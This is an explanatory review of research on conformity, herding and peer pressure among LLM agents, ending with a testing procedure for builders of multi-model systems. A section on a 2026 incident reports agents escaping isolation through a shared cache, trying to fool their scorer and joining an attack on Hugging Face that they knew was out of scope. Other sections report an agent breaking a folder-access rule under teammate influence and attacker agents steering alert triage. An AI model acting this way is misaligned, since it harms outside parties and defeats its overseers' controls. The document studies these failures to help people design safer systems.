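With 60 of 100 agents on the first label, $m$ is 0.2. An agent with a majority force of 3 picks that label with probability ½ × (tanh 0.6 + 1) = 0.77. If the whole group updated at that rate, about 77 agents would support the label, and a second update would raise that to 96. With a majority force of 0.8, support would fall to 58 agents and then 56. The threshold between growth and decline for a small majority is a force of 1, where an agent picks the label with a probability about equal to its current share of the group.

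Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even in a unanimous group, an agent strays to the other label with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ agents has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ strays at a time. That number falls below one when

$$\beta > \frac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which works out at about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the size of the group. Majority force also weakened in most models as the group grew, so each model has a size beyond which its copies can't realistically agree.

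| Model | Largest group able to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | At least 1,000, the largest size tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in 20 runs with 50 agents. Developers have since replaced these models, so these group sizes are weak evidence about current ones.

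De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 relationships that a person can maintain, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is loose, because a thousand people who could each read a complete tally might also settle on a label quickly. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says that one can predict how a whole group will behave from a single measured number. That holds only for a given group size, since the number changes as the group grows.

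The more capable models followed the majority more strongly, whereas on exam questions the more accurate models tend to yield less. The two results are compatible because the labels here were arbitrary, so the models could reach agreement only by following the majority. When the weaker models departed from it, they were mostly behaving erratically.

### Groups that stay where they start

Models do have preferences about most real questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "globalism" and "nationalism" to "cats" and "dogs". They added a bias $h$ towards the first position:

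$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

When only 10 of 100 agents support position A, $m$ is −0.8. If the agents run a model with a majority force of 2 and a bias towards A of 0.2, each picks A 8% of the time. That is less than the current 10%, so support for A falls slightly and settles at about 6%. If the bias is 0.4, each agent picks A 17% of the time, and support grows until A wins. From an even split, support for A would grow in both cases, because agents would pick A 69% of the time with a bias of 0.2 and 83% of the time with a bias of 0.4.

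A group can get stuck on the position its agents like less if the majority force is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

For a majority force of 2, this limit is 0.27. When groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always ended up agreeing on "gender self-identification". When 90% of the copies started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended in agreement on that position instead. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B returned to "gender self-identification" from every starting point, and Gemma groups did the same with "renewable energy" when the alternative was "fossil fuels".

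More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the formula, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the less favoured position. The limit separated the groups that stayed on that position from those that returned to the favoured one.

The term "collective misalignment" overstates what this experiment shows, because "aligned" means only the position that the group reaches from an even split. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes the groups as making wrong decisions, but many of the pairs are political disputes or matters of taste.

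The design also favours conformity. The agents saw no arguments, could not see their own earlier answer, and ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. In other experiments, reasoning lowered conformity, and seeing their earlier answer made some models far more resistant to peer pressure. The percentages are therefore best read as results for agents shown only a list of votes.

### Ten agents and a thousand

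An agent in a large system may see only the few others it deals with. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this case with GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 Instruct. They used a version of the naming game in which both agents in a pair choose between two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers both words from its last five encounters.

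An agent in this game can have any of 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers recorded the probability that each model would choose each word. They could then simulate thousands of agents without calling the model each time.

Interaction among 24 agents could create a preference where a single agent had none, or strengthen or reverse an existing one. Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Models that started with almost the same preference could also settle on different words. Given "her" and "his", Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

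Larger groups were more predictable. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with size:

| Agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but chance largely averages out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories always determines the result. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Someone who tested a system with ten agents could therefore see varied outcomes and miss a bias that would decide the result every time with a thousand.

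This seems to conflict with the finding that large groups fail to agree, but the agents in that finding had to respond to a list of the whole group, while the agents here responded to five encounters. Large groups of Llama agents did fail to agree on two of the eleven word pairs.

The words were only tokens to match, and the prompt rewarded matching, so a group settling on "African" does not show a view about anyone. The experiment is good evidence that group size matters, but much weaker evidence about which social biases a working system would develop.

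### Runaway hits

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents judge items in an adaptation of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs. Some of those people first saw how often others had downloaded each song.

Each of 13 models chose among the same 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a persona with its own taste in music. It saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In an independent world of 1,440 agents, no agent saw what others had recommended. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In eight "strong influence" worlds, the songs were also sorted by popularity.

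The main measure compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, $p_i$, with its share in the independent world, $q_i$:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A song whose share rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 to the total. The total is zero if visible counts don't change any song's share.

Counts changed the outcome for every model. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as much under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The eight models without reasoning diverged about three times as much as the five with it, although GPT-5 nano was an exception among the five.

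The winners also varied between worlds that had started identically. Under strong influence, all 13 models showed harmful herding, meaning that the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. When agents saw no counts, two random halves of a population gave each song almost the same share of recommendations, so the models had stable preferences that the feedback overrode.

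Human crowds partly recovered from herding in the Music Lab experiment, where popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first in 15 of the 16 worlds. Among the models, the change averaged close to zero under strong influence. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs and could sample as many as they liked. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced their herding.

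Models that scored higher on a general capability index herded less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline as models improve. De Marzo and colleagues expect collective misalignment to increase, because more capable models follow majorities more closely. Both could be right, since a capable model that has read the lyrics has grounds for its own choice, while one that sees only a list of votes has little else to go on.

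### Committed minorities

A few agents that never change their position can also change a group's view. Hashemi and colleagues cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery et al., 2025), in which committed minorities overturned conventions that a population had already adopted. Each committed agent keeps adding the same answer to what others see, and the agents it converts do the same, so the minority can succeed without persuading everyone directly.

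Stubborn agents can change a group's position, and on some topics the change lasts after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that favoured "gender self-identification". The group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that position after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some combinations of model and topic, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to change a group's position.

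Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found recovery in a setting closer to real work. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in pairs, remembered five encounters and were rewarded for making the same choice, so the prompt encouraged conformity. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some copies with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

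If the honest agents dismiss the alert 65% of the time and four of the twelve agents are attackers, the share of dismissals that an agent meets is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.65 + 4}{12} = 77\%$$

Before any attack, Magistrali and Shani measured how agents responded to different numbers of remembered dismissals. They used these measurements to forecast how often honest agents would dismiss the alert with two, four and five attackers. The forecasts were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the actual rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%.

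When six attackers were replaced with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, average behaviour returned close to its original level. According to the fitted curve, this happened because the agents' response to their peers was too weak to keep the group in a second stable position once the pressure ended. This agrees with the majority-force theory, in which only some combinations of force and bias trap a group. Llama 3.1 8B was also the model that always recovered in the example about gender.

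The recovery has limits. After the researchers removed attackers without replacing them, all four groups later drifted back to mostly dismissing the alert, at least for a while. The alert was also a borderline case, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong.

### Copies and mixtures

All of these large-group experiments used copies of one model, although the agents in the song experiment had different personas. The closest evidence on mixtures comes from the 24-agent naming games with three related models, where the agents usually adopted the strongest model's label.

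The majority-force formula predicts that a mixed group near an even split should move towards agreement if the average majority force of its agents is above 1. If half the agents have a majority force of 2 and half have 0.5, the average is 1.25, so a majority should form. But the agents at 0.5 would go against a unanimous group about 27% of the time, so complete agreement would be very unlikely. None of these studies tested this prediction, and agents might respond differently if they knew which model each peer ran on.

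### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software cache, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' messages to each other and their private reasoning.

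Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as specified, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. According to METR, agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

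Some messages look like peer pressure. Agents acting as recruiters urged others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, and one ended its appeal with "please honor commit". In a message that OpenAI published, an agent noted that the exploit was outside its scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

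But conformity is only one possible explanation for this incident. The board gave agents working tools as well as contact with peers, and the sharp rise followed a technical success. Agents may have taken requests from others as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so many may have reached the same decision because they reasoned alike. There was no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks and tools but couldn't see their peers, so these causes can't be separated.

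The agents shared a mistake that illustrates the problem. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings, which would have been enough to pass. They didn't use this method because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they obtained the strings. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it. They may have copied the error from one another, or each may have misjudged the scoring independently after reading the paper.

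The agents often coordinated effectively. They divided up work, shared files and copied useful conventions, such as personal inboxes, from one another. METR concludes that together they reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Agents that coordinate well can still cause serious harm if they are coordinating an attack.

### Teammates who change their minds

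*Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by the security company Check Point that tested one part of this story. Laurmaa placed an agent in a finance team and barred it from a folder containing a file it needed. The agent could obey only by reporting that it was stuck. Before each step, it read scripted messages from ten teammates.

The agent was less likely to break the rule against opening the folder when teammates argued for breaking it. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without such arguments, but in only 9 to 17% when teammates insisted, weighed up the pros and cons or asked it to return a favour. It was more likely to open the folder when teammates promised to obey the rule and then reported breaking it, even though they gave no reasons and asked for nothing. Violations rose from 44% with no such reversals to 98% with eight.

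Check Point sells security products. Laurmaa does not name the model, so others can't repeat the test. The scenario was tuned to make the agent undecided, which left more room for influence than a clear-cut rule would have. A reversal may also have carried information, since it suggested opening the folder was possible and had no immediate consequences.

In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason. If other models are similar, peers may have influenced more agents in the Hugging Face attack than just those that mentioned them.

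## What can a builder change?

Trying to limit peer pressure by choosing the model with the highest Resistance, or by adding an instruction to stand firm, can make a system less accurate, because a model that isn't swayed by its peers' wrong answers may not be swayed by their correct ones either.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly when alone. One yields easily, with a Resistance and a Receptivity of 75%. The other holds out, with a Resistance of 95% and a Receptivity of 25%. Each model then sees the answers of peers who are unanimously right on a share $p$ of the questions and unanimously wrong on the rest. If the peers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a model with a solo accuracy of $a$ can expect to score

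$$\text{Accuracy} = p\,[a + (1-a)\times\text{Receptivity}] + (1-p)\times a\times\text{Resistance}$$

The formula assumes that a model never gives up a right answer that its peers share, and never finds the right answer if it and its peers were all wrong. Out of 100, the yielding model scores $60 + 35p$ and the resistant one $76 + 9p$, so the yielding model does better once $p$ exceeds 16/26, or about 0.62. With peers that are right half the time, the yielding model scores 77.5 and the resistant one 80.5. With peers that are right 80% of the time, the yielding model scores 88.0 and the resistant one 83.2.

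In practice, peers tend to miss the same hard questions as the model. If they are right on 90% of the questions the model got right but only 40% of those it got wrong, they are still right on 80% overall. The yielding model then scores 84.0 and the resistant one 81.6, so the choice between them matters less.

### Instructions to stand firm

Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off in their 23 open-weight models by comparing their usual test with six variants meant to reduce conformity. Of these, Zhu and colleagues proposed Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation in 2024, Weng and colleagues proposed Empowered Persona and Reflection, and Hussain and Nielbo wrote the other two. Each cell of the table gives the change in Resistance, then the change in Receptivity, in percentage points.

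| Method | Change to the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a wrong answer that nobody else gives | +1.5, −3.7 | −0.7, −3.7 | +0.1, −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how the peers framed their answers | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | You are a confident expert who relies on your own knowledge | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
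| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change your answer only if you can identify a specific reason | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | Work through the question step by step before deciding | +2.6, +2.2 | +4.7, −10.0 | +5.9, −7.3 |

All the methods except Reasoning-first demand an immediate answer. On each dataset, the average results for these five methods and for no intervention fall close to a straight line. On MMLU, the line calculated from the published averages is

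$$\text{Resistance} \approx 104 - 0.48 \times \text{Receptivity}$$

so each extra point of Resistance costs about two points of Receptivity.

Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model answering immediately has only its own inclination and its peers' assertions to go on. Confident peers sound the same whether they are right or wrong, so an instruction can make the model trust its peers less but can't help it identify which ones to distrust. Anchored Reconsideration, which they designed to favour neither side, involved the same trade-off.

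The line is only approximate. On MMLU, Question Distillation is about two points above it, and lowered Receptivity by little more than one point for each point of Resistance gained. That difference might be due to chance, but it makes Question Distillation the most promising of these five prompts to try.

A two-for-one trade can also be worth making, because Receptivity affects only the questions that the model got wrong. Based on the average changes for Reflection on MMLU, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly on its own would gain from Reflection if its peers were right on fewer than about 67% of questions. For a model that answers half correctly on its own, the limit would be about 34%.

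### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering roughly halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%, in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues. The peers there never agreed on a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made the models better at judging their peers' answers or just less likely to follow them, right or wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo tested reasoning with both right and wrong peers. Across MMLU as a whole, reasoning slightly raised both Resistance and Receptivity, but neither gain was statistically significant. On the 20 subjects where one can usually work out the answer, it raised Resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and Receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much on the recall subjects.

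On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning raised Resistance and lowered Receptivity, as most of the other methods did. A model can't work out SimpleQA answers by reasoning, though it can work out many GPQA answers. But the models got only 36.9% of GPQA questions right on their own, and mistaken reasoning is not a sound basis for judging peers.

Hussain and Nielbo split the subjects after seeing the results, though a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way. The meaning of the gain in Receptivity is less clear. Almost all the models had to give their first answers immediately, so reasoning alone would probably have corrected some of their wrong answers. The study had no condition in which models reasoned without peers. The higher accuracy is useful either way, but it may come from better problem-solving rather than better use of what the peers said.

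Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a clearer downside. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then saw responses from six scripted peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation. The table restates their results as Resistance and Receptivity.

| Model | Resistance (%) | Receptivity (%) |
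|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.6 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B (version 0.3) | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5 | 98.2 |

The most resistant model hardly ever accepted a correction, while the most receptive one copied almost any answer its peers gave. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44% of their answers even when all six peers only said they were unsure, so some of the changes were not conformity.

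Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Models gave up 15.6% of their right answers when the group was split and 62.9% when their peers were unanimously wrong. The share of wrong answers they corrected rose less, from 32.7% with a split group to 51.5% when their peers were unanimously right.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Compared with that group, a unanimously right group had three more votes for the right answer, while a unanimously wrong group had three fewer and also had five more votes for a single wrong answer. The questions a model got wrong were probably also harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. When the group was unanimous, models lost 62.9% of their right answers and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, a much smaller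 gap.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of right answers lost to unanimously wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made models less likely to accept a correct answer. Asking models to reconsider after their second answer had a similar effect. It reduced the losses to 41.2%, and it reduced the corrections from 52.7% to 33.4%. (The starting figures are slightly higher than those above because they include runs in which one peer had a senior job title.)

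Qu and colleagues suggest that models stuck to their first-round reasoning, even when it was wrong, because it was still in the conversation. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, the model had no earlier reasoning to stick to. This difference might explain why only one of the two studies found that reasoning could increase Receptivity, although the models and questions also differed.

With a tool, a model could check an answer without relying on its own derivation. A coding agent could run a peer's program, for example, and a research agent could look up a disputed date. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to raise both Resistance and Receptivity on tasks where reasoning doesn't, but they have not tested this.

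### When agents see each other's answers

Soffer and colleagues propose that every agent commit to an answer before seeing the others' answers, and that the system combine those answers before discussion begins. They did not test this. But in the mixed groups that Wynn and colleagues studied, a vote on the first answers usually beat a vote after debate.

In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, which used a much larger group, hiding other agents' choices prevented herding. When agents could see the recommendation counts, also sorting the songs by popularity increased the divergence from independent choices in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by 65% on average. A builder who has to show the counts can therefore reduce herding somewhat by shuffling the list. Lowering the temperature setting from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes the models' outputs less random, did not reduce herding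 among the models without reasoning.

If the agents go on to discuss their answers, the builder must also decide whether each agent will see its own first answer. Keeping it in the prompt can protect a right answer, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B in Ni and Zou's tests, but it can also protect a wrong one. The better choice depends on the model and how reliable its peers are.

The speaking order matters too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models debate Reddit dilemmas. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict that the poster was not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The dilemmas have no correct verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which order is more accurate.

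Rewriting the instructions had less predictable effects. Deleting the section about the models' goals did not change how often they revised their verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to prioritize convincing their opponent, the models revised less and reached agreement less often. That instruction could suit a system in which a separate judge decides, but not one that needs the debaters to agree.

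### Names, roles and credentials

A typical debate prompt labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested debates without those labels. Five copies of one model debated questions, and each saw one other copy's answer.

They describe an agent as giving each possible answer some weight, and choosing answers in proportion to their weights. After each round, it adds $w_{\text{self}}$ to the weight of its own last answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to that of its peer's. If the two answers differ, then

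$$P(\text{peer's answer}) - P(\text{own answer}) = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{\text{total weight}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ are the weights of the two answers before the exchange, and the total includes the additions. The first bracket is the agent's preference between the answers, and the second is the effect of the labels.

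For example, an agent might start with a weight of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and none on any other. If it then adds 1 to its own answer and 4 to its peer's, the weights become 4 and 6, and it gives the peer's answer 60% of the time, although it first preferred its own. If it can't tell which answer is its own and adds 2.5 to each, it gives the peer's answer 45% of the time.

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four datasets. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels shifted the model towards its peer's answer. The shift was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions from MMLU. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and repeated its own in 19%. Without labels, it switched in 51% and repeated its own in 49%.

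Removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones, which is better evidence than the even split, since agents tossing a coin would also split evenly. For Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered the rate at which a right agent adopted its peer's wrong answer by 64.3%, but lowered the rate at which a wrong agent adopted its peer's right answer by only 14.9%. Harmful switches also fell by a larger proportion in most of the other combinations. Removing labels is easy and therefore worth trying, though in a mixed system a model's writing style might still reveal which answers are its own.

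Removing job titles may also help. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in a split group a title such as "team leader", models gave up 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6% without the title, and corrected a slightly smaller share of their wrong ones.

They also found that models moved towards the titled peers' answer more often as the number of titled peers rose from one to five, whether that answer was right or wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so each added title also moved one vote to the titled peers' side. Much of the rise may therefore come from models siding with the majority.

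Some labels have to stay. For example, an agent needs to know which messages come from its coordinator. Soffer and colleagues suggest authenticating agents outside the model, since a model can't verify a claim such as "safety-audited" in its prompt. They have not tested this. Authentication would stop an agent from claiming a status it lacks, but models could still give too much weight to a genuine status.

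Soffer and colleagues and Qu and colleagues both recommend weighting answers by evidence instead of by labels. The evidence could be an agent's past accuracy on the same kind of task, or a check of each option against the question. Neither study tested this. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work, which is to give more weight to better-reasoned answers, but this could reward the longest argument, as in Ko and colleagues' experiments.

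### Which model decides

Laustsen and colleagues found that the judge affects the outcome of a disagreement more than the persuader does, so a builder has to choose the judge carefully. The obvious candidate is the model that scores best alone.

The formula for expected accuracy suggests that choosing the model that is most accurate alone can be a mistake. Suppose the peers are right on 80% of questions. A model that is right on 84% alone, with a Resistance of 95% and a Receptivity of 25%, would score 86.4%. A model that is right on 80% alone, with a Resistance and Receptivity of 75%, would score 88%. These scores come only from the formula, so a builder should test live models before relying on them.

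A system may also need one agent to take responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. That alone brings the average to

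$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

Teams tended to sacrifice more lives to save money than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team running on Mythos Preview than for a single agent, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. As with conformity, a model's result on one test did little to predict its result on the next.

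Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager approve all the work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat partly closed it on the sepsis task for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close it.

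Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though its effect varied across models. The most reliable measure combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the system's safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. In a separate test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. Combining an independent ethics lead with a safety document gave the best results for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that test.

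Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none checks the whole. On the sepsis task, the single agents' advantage shrank by 84% when the researchers controlled for three behaviours: whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. For the recommender, the same analysis consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

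Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified these behaviours from the transcripts. The researchers had given it each run's final result, which may have biased its judgments, although it had to quote evidence for them.

Diffusion of responsibility differs from conformity because no agent has to abandon an answer, but it affects the same design choices. A builder might add reviewers to a mixed system in the hope that a different model will catch a shared mistake. These results suggest that somebody also needs the job and the authority to fix it. The results come only from Claude teams, so they don't show which model should lead a mixed system.

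### A test to run before mixing models

The published rates are too specific to their tasks and versions to replace a builder's own test. The following test would cover most of the effects that researchers have found:

1. **Fix the setup.** Collect questions with known answers from the actual task. Use the exact model versions, system prompts, labels and reasoning settings that the system will use.
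2. **Measure each model alone.** Have each model answer every question several times. Then ask it to reconsider without showing it any peers, to see how often it changes its answer anyway.
3. **Test both right and wrong peers.** Show each model unanimously wrong peers on the questions it got right, and unanimously right peers on those it got wrong. This gives its Resistance and Receptivity.
4. **Vary the split.** With five peers, try every division from one wrong peer to five. Include cases in which the only correct peer has another model's label.
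5. **Run live discussions.** Let the real models discuss the questions in both synchronous and round-robin formats. Three models can speak in six different orders, and each may give a different result.
6. **Compare accuracy.** Set the discussion's final answers against those of the best model alone and against a simple vote on the first answers.

Measuring Receptivity takes the most questions, because a good model gets few wrong. If a model is right on 80% of 500 questions, its Resistance is measured on the 400 it got right, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Its Receptivity is measured on only the 100 it got wrong, with a margin of about 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 1,850 questions. Using harder questions would reduce the number needed, but the measured Receptivity might then not apply to the model's ordinary work.

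The live discussions also show how often the peers are right when a model is wrong, which the scripted tests can't show. If the questions have no correct answers, the builder can still check whether the outcome changes with the speaking order or with the names on the messages. If discussion does no better than a vote on the models' first answers, the builder can keep the mixture of models and drop the discussion.
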